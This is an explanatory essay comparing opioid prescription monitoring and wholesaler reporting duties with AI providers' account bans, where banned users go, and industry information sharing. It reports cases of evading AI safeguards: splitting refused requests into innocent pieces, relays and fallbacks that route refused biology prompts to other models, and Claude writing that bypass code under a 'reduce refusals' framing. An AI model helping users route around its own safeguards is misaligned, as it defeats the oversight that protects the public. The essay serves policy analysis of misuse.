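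Joshi and colleagues found that mandates were associated with increases in opioid deaths of 14% among White people, 23% among Black people and 32% among Hispanic people. Deaths from prescription-type opioids also rose, by 11% among Black people and 14% among Hispanic people. One possible reason is that doctors who faced a mandate were quicker to stop prescribing to Black and Hispanic patients. Another is that these patients had more trouble getting addiction treatment.

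The researchers warn that their study can't show that mandates caused the deaths. They also found that laws making naloxone easier to get were associated with a 16% rise in opioid deaths. Naloxone reverses overdoses, so it is unlikely to have caused the rise. States probably passed these laws because deaths were already rising, and the same could be true of mandates.

The earlier research is even less conclusive. Of the 13 studies of overdoses and other adverse events that Rhodes and colleagues reviewed, only two had significant results, one finding fewer opioid deaths and the other more. Four studies of heroin deaths found no link with monitoring programs. A separate study in the review examined 22 states individually and found that heroin treatment admissions rose significantly in ten after their programs began and fell in three. But all the data in the review ended by 2014, before most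 states had mandates and before the worst years of the fentanyl epidemic.

### Why the studies disagree

One reason is that "monitoring program" can mean several things. Suppose a state passes a law in 2005, opens a searchable website in 2008 and requires doctors to use it from 2013. Studies could date the program to any of those years. If heroin deaths start rising in 2010, the whole increase comes after the program began if a study uses 2005 or 2008, but part of it comes before if the study uses 2013.

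Even studies of the same kind of law classify states differently. Buchmueller and Carey count ten states with mandates by the end of 2013, while Joshi and colleagues count two in 2013, partly because they exclude laws that apply only to limited settings such as pain clinics. A state can therefore count as monitored in one study and be part of the unmonitored comparison group in another.

The reformulation of OxyContin in August 2010 is another complication. OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone designed to release the drug slowly, but people had learned to crush the pills to get the full dose at once. After the manufacturer switched to a pill that was harder to crush, many people who misused OxyContin switched to heroin. Balestra and colleagues cite a study by Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) that found that each prescription-opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

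The new pill reached every state at about the same time, but its effect was largest where people used the most opioids. Comparing states therefore removes only the part of the effect that they shared. States with severe opioid problems were also more likely to tighten their monitoring, and most of the early mandates came between 2011 and 2013. Suppose that heroin deaths rose by 3 per 100,000 people in a state with a new mandate and by 1 in a state without one. Even if the new pill caused all of the increase in both states, a simple comparison would lead us to attribute 2 deaths per 100,000 to the mandate.

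Florida shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In 2010, 90 of the 100 doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone in the country worked there. After the state's monitoring program began in 2011, sales of oxycodone and hydrocodone fell by about 30% over four years. Between 2010 and 2015, heroin deaths increased fivefold. Balestra and colleagues present this as an example of what a monitoring program can do. But Florida also passed laws against pill mills around that time, and the new OxyContin had just come out. A year after the database opened, few Florida doctors had registered to use it, so doctors checking records probably didn't cause most of the fall in sales.

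Fentanyl makes studies of later years especially hard to interpret. Dealers mix it into heroin, often unevenly, so a dose that was safe one week can kill the next. Someone who switched from pills to heroin in 2017 therefore faced a greater risk than someone who switched in 2007. Even if the same number of people switched, a study of later years would find more deaths. And if fentanyl reached states with mandates first, researchers could mistake its effect for that of the mandates.

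The hospital data avoid much of this problem because they end in 2011, before the surge in fentanyl deaths and only about a year after the new OxyContin appeared. They are some of the best evidence that monitoring itself moved some people from pills to heroin.

Differences in when states started their programs can also distort the results. Suppose a program raises the heroin death rate by 1 per 100,000 people each year, starting with its first, as more people switch. State A starts its program in 2010 and State B in 2014. Between 2013 and 2014, the death rate rises by 1 in both states. A study that compares B with A subtracts one rise from the other and wrongly finds that B's program had no effect. Newer methods avoid this mistake by comparing B only with states that haven't started a program. Balestra and colleagues used such a method to check their prescription results, and those results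 changed little.

A program may also affect the neighboring states it is compared with. When Avilova compared all monitored counties with all unmonitored ones, programs seemed to have no effect on opioid volume or deaths. She found an effect only when she limited the unmonitored counties to those with no monitored neighbors. If opioid volume and deaths fall on both sides of a border, comparing the two sides will make the program look ineffective.

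The evidence suggests that deaths from prescription-type opioids fell modestly after states introduced electronic access, and that some people moved to heroin, mainly in places where many already depended on pills. It doesn't show that monitoring reduced opioid deaths overall. The large increases reported in studies of mandates are the least certain findings, because those laws arrived at about the same time as the new OxyContin and the spread of fentanyl.

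### When displacement cancels the benefit

Whether a restriction reduces harm depends on how many people find a substitute and how dangerous the substitute is. Suppose a program blocks *N* people who cause an average harm of *h*₀ per person per year, to themselves or others. A share *s* of them switch to a substitute and then cause an average harm of *h*₁ per person per year. The rest stop and cause none.

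Total harm is *N* × *h*₀ before the restriction and *s* × *N* × *h*₁ afterward. It falls only if *s* × *N* × *h*₁ is less than *N* × *h*₀. Dividing both sides by *N* × *h*₁ gives the condition:

*s* < *h*₀ / *h*₁

If the substitute is twice as harmful, *h*₀/*h*₁ is 1/2, so total harm falls only if fewer than half of the blocked users move. If the substitute is half as harmful, *h*₀/*h*₁ is 2, and total harm always falls because no more than 100% of users can move. The table shows the results for 100 people who each caused one unit of harm before the restriction.

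| Harm from the substitute | Total if 40 people move | Total if 60 move | Total if all 100 move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Half as much | 20 | 30 | 50 |

An estimated 18 people started heroin for every 100 who lost prescriptions, so *s* is about 0.18, and total harm rises if heroin is more than about 5.6 times (1 ÷ 0.18) as harmful as the prescriptions were. At the ends of the estimated range, 6% and 26%, the break-even points are about 17 times and 4 times. Heroin mixed with fentanyl could plausibly be that much more dangerous than a legal prescription, especially since many patients who lost prescriptions were probably at little risk of overdose.

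The formula is easy to misuse because its two averages describe different groups. Suppose 90 of 100 blocked patients are at low risk, with a harm of 1 each, and the other 10 are addicted, with a harm of 20 each, for a total of 290. The 90 stop taking opioids, while the 10 switch to heroin, which doubles their harm to 40 each. Total harm rises to 400, even though only 10% of the patients switched and heroin was only twice as dangerous for them.

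The formula still gives the right answer if *h*₀ is the average for all 100 patients (2.9) and *h*₁ is the average for the 10 who switched (40), in which case the condition is that fewer than 7.25% switch. Someone who knew only that heroin doubled a person's risk would have put the limit at 50%. People already at the greatest risk are often the most likely to look for a substitute, so a small amount of displacement can do a lot of harm.

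The formula also leaves out people who never start. Balestra and colleagues found that electronic programs reduced prescriptions to patients with no recent opioid use by 22.5%. Some of those patients might otherwise have become addicted years later, and a study that counts deaths soon after a program begins will miss most of this benefit. But the formula also ignores harm to people who stop, such as patients left in severe pain.

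The same condition applies when an AI provider bans an account. A scammer who moves to a model that is half as useful may do half as much damage, in which case the ban reduces harm even if every banned scammer moves. But *h*₁ measures the harm each person causes, not the quality of the tool, so the ban may achieve nothing if the scammer makes up for the weaker model by sending twice as many messages.

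## What AI providers do with a flag, and where banned users go

After flagging an account, an AI provider can block a request, investigate the customer or close the account. Closing an account takes minutes, but the user may open another one or move to a different model. The effect of a ban therefore depends on where banned users go and what they can do there.

### From a flag to a ban

The first response is often automatic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic's most capable models block some requests as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For riskier requests that both attackers and defenders might make, Anthropic has a trusted access program for security professionals.

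Blocking a request leaves the account open, so the user can try asking for the parts separately. OpenAI's report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who, when ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, asked for pieces of code with innocent uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators therefore look at patterns of behavior rather than single exchanges.

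They can also use evidence from outside the company, which a second review needs most. In one OpenAI case, a customer opened a ChatGPT account with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages (fake emails meant to steal passwords or install malware). Anthropic found an influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track Russia's Wagner Group.

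Investigators then look for connected accounts and activity. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single account because the operator hosted them all on the same infrastructure. But links can also lead to harmless work. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of freelancers developing software for attack drones, and the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs. A provider that bans people rather than accounts would close all nine.

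A provider can also ask for identification before deciding whether to ban an account. Anthropic may require it when an account shows signs of unauthorized resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

Providers usually do more than ban an account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how Google disables misusers' accounts and projects, then uses the cases to improve its classifiers and Gemini models. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. OpenAI also shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities. A later section covers what companies tell the police.

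The companies chose which cases to publish, so these show what can follow a flag but not what usually does.

### How one blocked request exposed a platform

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. The virus causes fever and severe pain. Such research can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

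Although the classifier blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.

The investigators found that such requests normally went through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, and they worked in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform disguised the origin of its traffic. It also reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which hid the scientists' prompts from Anthropic.

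The platform's developers were easier to observe because they used Claude to help build their software through resellers and false accounts that the zero-data-retention arrangement didn't cover. They described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals, and built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relays, and notified the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through companies with zero data retention.

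The developers also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. One automated test checked that a prompt Claude would normally refuse did not reach Claude. They presented this work to Claude as a way to reduce excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit documents about it.

The ban didn't keep the operator out, but the classifier led the platform to send its most sensitive questions to models other than Claude. Anthropic couldn't see how well those models answered, so it couldn't tell whether the researchers lost anything.

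The investigation also depended on some luck. Zero data retention had removed the researchers' history, so Anthropic relied on a blocked request and the developers' carelessness. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's conclusions because it withheld the names of the countries and institutions. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with a standard catalog of hacking techniques and gave the user a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Because the score is a sum, a user who builds working malware can score high even if investigators find no victim.

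The most common activity was developing malware, which 560 of the users did (67%). Only 54 used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a network, but this was the strongest sign of a high-risk user. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), so a monitor that looked mainly for expert hackers would miss many of the users who got the most dangerous help.

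The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Better detection could explain the whole increase. Suppose 600 low-risk and 300 higher-risk misusers are active in each half of the year. The provider catches 20% of the low-risk group in both halves, but it catches 20% of the higher-risk group in the first half and 50% in the second.

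| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk users banned | 120 | 120 |
| Higher-risk users banned | 60 | 150 |
| Higher-risk share of bans | 33% | 56% |

The share rises from 33% to 56% even though the number of misusers and their behavior haven't changed.

Changes in the requests are some evidence of a real shift. Between the two halves, searching for accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing tools such as malware became 12% less common. But a monitor that had become better at noticing break-ins in progress would produce the same pattern. Better models may also have raised the scores, because the formula includes the model's contribution.

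The selection of accounts adds more uncertainty. From the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, the researchers chose only the 832 that had enough detail to classify. Someone who runs a whole break-in through Claude probably leaves more detail than someone who asks for one script.

A count of bans would be no better as a measure of misuse. If a company bans half as many accounts next year, there may be fewer misusers, or they may have become better at hiding or moved to a competitor. The number of accounts can also be very different from the number of people. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to a single Chinese technology firm, Alibaba.

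OpenAI's figures also show that misuse continues, but not whether it is rising or falling. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in under two years. A year later, its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added a Russian and an Iranian influence operation.

Researchers who study prescription monitoring can check its results against death certificates, hospital admissions and drug shipments, which are recorded whether or not a monitor flags anyone. The closest equivalents for AI are victims' reports of scams and computer break-ins, but victims rarely know whether the attacker used AI, let alone which company's model.

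### Where banned users go

A banned user who wants to keep using AI can open a new account, use a relay, switch to another company's model or run an open-weight model.

A banned user who opens a new account gets access to the same model again. Besides the case of the biology platform's operator, Anthropic describes how Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. OpenAI found that Stop News, a Russian influence operation it had exposed in October 2024, was using ChatGPT again the following year. The operators were still posting on websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets, but they generated far fewer images than before.

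A relay can also give a banned user the same model without having to maintain an account. Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than the older ones with weaker safeguards, to draft an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal focused on weakening the virus. A separate network of fake dating apps used relays to send about 2.4 million AI-written messages in two weeks. Investigators found that the network had reached at least 25,000 people.

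Relay customers don't always get the model they pay for. Anthropic found a reseller of cheap "Claude" access that secretly sent requests to a different model and stole its customers' login details. Conversely, the sellers of Xanthorox, an underground service, advertised it as an independent model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on commercial models whose safeguards the operators had bypassed. A misuser who seems to have left the large AI companies may therefore still be sending requests to one of them, and that company can cut off the service if it finds the service's accounts.

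Some users choose another company's model because it refuses less. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's best model, because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

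Showing that a ban caused a user to switch providers is harder. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z in 2024. The following year, Anthropic exposed an operation on Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the same actor. The actor may have moved to Claude because of OpenAI's ban, or may have been using both companies' models all along. The dating-app network used several companies' models at once, with Claude writing most of the conversations, another model suggesting short replies and a third making pictures.

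There is less direct evidence of misusers moving to open-weight models, partly because AI companies can't see what people do on their own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but later that month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

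The user's other reports described a much larger program with hundreds of staff and its own copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI's evidence doesn't show whether one of those models or people planned the Takaichi campaign. Anthropic also found a Chinese military researcher who was using Claude while running another model on an internal network. Such a user could switch almost immediately because the substitute is already installed.

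| Where the user goes | Model the user gets | Who may still see the requests |
|---|---|---|
| New account | The same one | The same provider |
| Relay | Usually the same one | The relay and the provider, mixed with other customers' requests |
| Another company's model | Often similar, sometimes with fewer refusals | The other company |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Somewhat weaker, with safeguards the user may be able to remove | Nobody else |

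Some misusers carry on without replacing the AI. After OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts of a Chinese influence operation that targeted the Philippines and Vietnam, part of the operation's network on X kept posting.

### How much a weaker substitute reduces harm

Heroin was deadlier than the pills it replaced, whereas substitute AI models have mostly been weaker than the originals. By the displacement condition from the previous section, a ban is therefore more likely to reduce total harm than a cut in prescriptions. But a misuser who opens a new account or uses an honest relay gets the same model, so the ban then reduces harm only by making them spend time and money.

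In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a weaker substitute reduced the danger. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model could have offered. Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards here, but its estimate fits the known limits of those models.

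In late 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the best hosted ones, so a banned user can download a model about as capable as the hosted models of 2025, which were used in much of the misuse that Guru and colleagues studied.

Many misusers don't need the best model. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a distillation campaign, involved its most powerful models, Fable and Mythos. A scammer who needs flirtatious messages in good English loses very little by switching to an older model, but someone who needs expert help with a difficult scientific problem may lose a lot, at least until open-weight models are as capable.

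Distillation helps substitute models catch up. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July 2026, and says that Alibaba used Claude's answers to improve Qwen. It also warns that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, but the concern is reasonable. If distillation makes the substitutes better, bans for every other kind of misuse become less effective.

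A misuser can do more harm with a weaker model if it refuses less. Suppose a misuser would cause one unit of harm with a hosted model that never refused. If the hosted model refuses half of the harmful requests, the harm falls to 0.5. If the misuser then switches to an open-weight model that is 70% as useful and removes its safeguards, the harm rises to 0.7.

Each misuser who switches then does 40% more harm than before the ban, so total harm falls only if fewer than about 71% of banned misusers switch (0.5 ÷ 0.7). The more a provider's classifiers already block, the less harm a ban can prevent.

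A ban can also deprive the provider of information. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead because the user came back to ChatGPT with a progress report. It would probably have missed this if it had closed the account after the first refusal. Anthropic likewise learned more about the biology platform after the operator returned. These cases support sometimes watching an account before closing it, provided the model refuses dangerous requests in the meantime. The argument is much weaker for a scammer who is taking money from victims every day.

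### Sharing information between AI companies

AI companies have no common database like the one that combines every pharmacy's sales, but they do share some information about misusers who may switch from one company to another.

Much of the formal sharing goes through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* set out what its members had agreed to share:

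- weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards)
- threats to the models, including suspected attackers and technical signs of their activity
- dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year later, reports that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) adds that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation.

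The agreement is much narrower than a prescription database. It focuses on risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary romance scammer. It also applies only to the forum's members, and someone looking for a permissive model to misuse may well find one elsewhere. The forum plans to try sharing with other AI companies too.

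Companies also share information directly. Anthropic told other AI companies how the dating-app network was using their models, and it gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had evaded their app-store reviews. Public reports help too. OpenAI was able to recognize the actor behind A2Z because of Anthropic's published account. But this kind of discovery depends on somebody reading a report and noticing a resemblance, whereas a doctor can search a prescription database for a patient by name during a visit.

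Names are also less useful for finding AI misusers. The biology platform's operator returned under new identities, so companies couldn't have found the new accounts from a shared list of old email addresses. A description of how the platform worked would have stayed useful for longer. Companies can share one without identifying customers, but each recipient has to search its own records for the same pattern.

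### Antitrust limits and the risk of a shared blacklist

US antitrust law limits agreements between competitors. Warning a rival about a hacker is unlikely to be illegal in itself, but an agreement that no company will serve a particular customer could look like an illegal boycott. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue that a proposed bill would help keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on security.

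*AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies sharing information about threats. Mills also reports critics' concern that the largest companies favor safety rules partly because the rules would protect them from smaller rivals. An information-sharing group that excluded those rivals could similarly protect the largest companies.

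AI providers may not need a formal antitrust exemption to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for this work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considers whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

Those contributors were considering an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, which would restrict competition much more than a warning about stolen API keys. The lawsuit in AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) also concerns an alleged slowdown, so it doesn't test whether companies may share records of misuse. It could still make their lawyers more cautious about any joint work.

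Even legal sharing could harm honest customers. If every company automatically banned the people on a common list, one company's mistake would shut a customer out of all of them. A later section covers how wrongful bans affect people.

The effect of sharing a list of banned users depends on what the second company does with it. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, 810 misusers and about 500 honest users were still flagged after a second review. Suppose the provider bans them all and shares the list, and all 1,310 people open accounts with another company that can recognize them. If that company bans everyone on the list, about 38% of the people it bans are honest.

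If it first checks its own records with a monitor that flags 90% of misusers and 1% of honest users, it flags 729 misusers and about five honest users, a precision of more than 99%. But if many of the honest users are security testers, the second monitor may make the same mistakes as the first. If it wrongly flags 40% of the honest users, or 200 people, precision falls to about 78%.

A prescription database shows the doctor a list of prescriptions rather than another doctor's decision to refuse the patient. AI companies can't copy this fully, because sharing the underlying records would give customers' prompts to a competitor. But a company can share the reason for a ban and its strongest evidence, and let the recipient investigate and decide for itself. This also reduces the antitrust risk, since the companies haven't agreed to refuse anyone.

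## Making wholesalers and resellers watch their own customers

Prescription databases track patients and prescribers. US drug control also requires wholesalers to watch the pharmacies that buy from them. AI developers that sell through cloud platforms and application companies have a similar problem, because another company deals with the person using the model.

### The duty to report suspicious orders

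A federal rule, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), requires wholesalers to run a system that detects suspicious orders for controlled substances, and to tell the local DEA office when they find one. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that deviate substantially from a normal pattern. Congress later wrote the same duty into the Controlled Substances Act. But the DEA (2026) explained in a letter to the NABP that neither the act nor the regulations set a numerical limit. Each wholesaler therefore decides how large an order is too large.

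A wholesaler must report a suspicious order, then either refuse to ship it or investigate and ship it only if diversion seems unlikely. Judge Pillard (2017) set out both duties in *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, an appeals court decision about a wholesaler that had a monitoring system but repeatedly failed to act on it.

### How Masters Pharmaceutical avoided reporting

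In 2009, Masters paid $500,000 to settle DEA charges that it had not reported suspicious hydrocodone orders from internet pharmacies. It also promised to build a better system. The new software set each pharmacy's limit for a drug at its highest monthly total over the previous six months. It held any order that put the pharmacy over that limit within 30 days, as well as orders that came unusually often or at unusual times.

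Suppose a pharmacy's limit for oxycodone is 6,000 tablets. It has ordered 5,500 in the past 30 days and now orders 1,000 more, so the software holds the new order. Under Masters' written procedure, an employee had to call the pharmacy for an explanation, verify the answer independently and obtain a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month. If the order still looked suspicious, Masters had to report it and could not ship it.

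The DEA found hundreds of held orders that employees had neither reported nor properly investigated. Sometimes employees deleted or reduced the order. In the example, cutting the order from 1,000 tablets to 500 brings the total back to 6,000, so the software no longer holds it. The pharmacy gets fewer pills, but the DEA never learns that the pharmacy tried to buy more. Pillard called such attempts "powerful evidence" that a pharmacy is operating illegally.

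When employees did call, they often accepted weak explanations. City View, a Florida pharmacy, said it needed large amounts of oxycodone because it served two small nursing homes and was near a medical center. Masters had no record of the homes' names or how many people lived there. Another pharmacy said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked whether those doctors would prescribe strong opioids. Employees frequently noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" but didn't tell the DEA.

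Masters argued that its software held back many innocent orders, so an order became suspicious only after an employee investigated it. The DEA replied that a suspicion requires much less evidence than a finding that diversion is likely. The court agreed that a held order counted as suspicious unless an investigation cleared it, and it let the DEA revoke Masters' registration to sell controlled substances. The low standard makes sense because the DEA combines reports from many companies, and a weak sign from one may matter more alongside signs from others.

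Basing a limit on a pharmacy's own history has another weakness. If Masters released enough held orders to bring one month's total to 7,000 tablets, the limit would rise to 7,000. A pharmacy that had always supplied drug dealers might never exceed its limit. The court therefore accepted that other signs can make an order suspicious. At one of Masters' customers, controlled substances made up 60% to 80% of medication sales. At another, patients paid cash for 85% of their controlled-substance prescriptions.

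### Reporting during the opioid crisis

Much larger wholesalers also failed to report. McKesson, one of the three largest, agreed to pay $13.25 million in 2008 over such violations. DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017) describes a second settlement over similar allegations, which also required McKesson to suspend sales of controlled substances from distribution centers in four states for several years. Another wholesaler, Morris & Dickson, failed to report thousands of unusually large oxycodone and hydrocodone orders and admitted wrongdoing in a settlement (DEA, 2024).

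The largest wholesalers reported suspicious orders at very different rates. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *McCaskill Report Shows 1.6 Billion Opioid Doses Entered Missouri from 2012-2017* states that McKesson and AmerisourceBergen each shipped about 650 million doses to the state. McKesson reported 16,714 suspicious orders there, while AmerisourceBergen reported 224. That is about one report for every 39,000 doses at McKesson and one for every 2.9 million at AmerisourceBergen.

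According to Becker's ASC, AmerisourceBergen explained that it investigated every order its software flagged instead of reporting them all. A low number of reports could therefore reflect either careful investigation or the kind of neglect the DEA found at Masters, and only the investigation files could show which.

The wholesalers also blamed the DEA. Gray (2017), testifying for their trade group, said the agency had expanded its requirements without publishing guidance, despite repeated requests. The DEA proposed new rules in *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* (2020). The trade group later said in Chain Drug Review that it was still waiting for the final version.

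### A secret limit for every pharmacy

States and local governments got stricter terms by suing. In 2022, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and, for ten years, to change how they monitor pharmacies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025). The monitoring terms are in the part of the settlement titled *Injunctive Relief* (2022).

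Each distributor must set a threshold for how much of each controlled substance a pharmacy can buy in a given period. The threshold takes into account the pharmacy's size, its past orders and the orders of similar pharmacies nearby, which makes it harder for a pharmacy with a long history of excessive orders to seem normal. Distributors must also look for warning signs such as many cash payments, patients from far away, or five or fewer prescribers who account for more than half of the prescriptions for the riskiest drugs.

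Other terms address the distributors' incentives. Sales staff cannot set or adjust thresholds, and their pay cannot fall because the company cut off a suspicious pharmacy. When a distributor reports an order, it must give a specific reason, and "order is of unusual size" is not enough.

The settlement also removes the choice that Masters had. If an order exceeds the threshold, the distributor must block and report it, even if the pharmacy has a good explanation. The pharmacy can ask for a higher threshold, but the distributor must review three months of the pharmacy's sales data before raising it. Distributors may not tell pharmacies what their thresholds are or warn them that they are getting close.

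A pharmacy can get around one distributor's threshold by splitting its orders among several. Suppose three distributors each allow a pharmacy 10,000 oxycodone tablets a month. The pharmacy can buy 9,000 from each, or 27,000 in all, without exceeding any threshold. The settlement therefore requires the distributors to fund a clearinghouse, run by an outside contractor, to combine their sales data. The clearinghouse can show each distributor the pharmacy's total of 27,000 without revealing how much each competitor sold. The distributors must contribute $39 million over ten years, less than 0.2% of the maximum settlement.

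The clearinghouse must also collect the names of pharmacies that a distributor has cut off over diversion concerns. Other distributors don't have to do the same, but if such a pharmacy buys only controlled substances from them, they must consider cutting it off and record their reasons if they decide against it. AI companies could share information about banned resellers in the same way, which would avoid the automatic blacklist discussed in the previous section.

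### Pharmacies that ran out

The thresholds took effect in July 2022, and some pharmacies soon had trouble getting drugs. Swetlitz (2023), in *Secret limits to stop ‘suspicious’ Xanax and Adderall orders*, reported that one New York pharmacist received about 3,700 pills for attention deficit disorder from Cardinal in January and 100 in February. A Salt Lake City pharmacy reached its limit for fentanyl lozenges, so Cardinal stopped shipping it any controlled substances. Its pharmacist turned away hundreds of patients, including some with cancer pain.

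Before the settlement, a pharmacist could explain a surge in demand and still get the drugs, according to NCJA's summary of press reports. The ban on shipping blocked orders probably accounts for much of the change. Some surges are legitimate. DEA's *Civil Unrest Q&A Suspicious Order Reporting* discusses pharmacies that need to replace looted stock or serve the customers of a neighboring pharmacy that has closed.

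The thresholds have also restricted access to the addiction treatment buprenorphine. Varisco, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing wholesale distributor barriers to buprenorphine access*, interviewed 46 pharmacists in California, Texas and West Virginia. Pharmacists in every group raised concerns about distributors with little prompting. One said that a store next to an addiction treatment center had reached its limit with two weeks left in the period. Another favored regular customers over people from out of town, to make sure there was enough for patients with conditions such as cancer.

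These accounts can't show how many pharmacies ran short or whether the thresholds reduced diversion. But Cardinal acknowledged to Swetlitz that thresholds had "caused some supply challenges" and said it worked with each customer to resolve them. AmerisourceBergen said regulators had left companies on a "legal and ethical tightrope" between supplying patients and limiting diversion. The DEA says it has no role in setting thresholds and has urged distributors to check that theirs don't delay access to buprenorphine.

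A former DEA attorney told Swetlitz that secrecy keeps pharmacies from arranging their orders to stay under the limits. Secrecy hasn't entirely prevented this. A pharmacist near Seattle sometimes bought double-strength pain pills for patients to cut in half, so he needed fewer pills to supply the same amount of the drug. He had a legitimate reason, but a dishonest pharmacist could do the same. An AI misuser can test a secret limit more easily, by opening several accounts and seeing which ones the provider blocks.

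### Who can see the user of a resold AI model

Two companies may stand between a student using an AI tutoring app and the model's developer. The app company deals with the student and may buy access to the model through a cloud platform.

| Company | What it may know | What it can shut off |
|---|---|---|
| App company | The student's login and history in the app | One student |
| Cloud platform | The app company's identity, billing and perhaps its logs | The app company |
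| Model developer | Requests from the app, if the contract lets it see them | The app company, or one student if requests carry user codes |

The app company can act most precisely, while the developer probably knows more about new kinds of misuse. If the developer sees only the app's API key, it has the same problem Cardinal had with the Salt Lake City pharmacy. Suppose the app has 10,000 users, 10 of whom misuse it. Shutting off the key stops those 10 but also blocks 9,990 honest users. If the developer also sees anonymous user codes, it can ask the app company to suspend only the 10.

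The app company may itself be a victim. In the earlier case of a stolen API key, Anthropic found that the thieves got the key through software vendors that served its owner. The thieves then used it to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain.

Anthropic doesn't leave monitoring of its most capable models entirely to the cloud platforms. Its *Covered Models* policy sets the same rules on stored records and automated safety checks for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as for Anthropic's own, so a customer can't avoid the checks by buying the same model elsewhere. The policy has applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 since June 2026. Other Claude models stay under each customer's existing agreement, which may allow zero data retention. The policy doesn't require an app company to identify its users.

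A developer could add such duties to its contracts with resellers. Before a distributor sells controlled substances to a new pharmacy, the settlement requires it to interview the pharmacist and ask which other distributors the pharmacy uses and whether any has cut it off. A developer could ask a new reseller similar questions, as well as how it verifies its users and who investigates flags.

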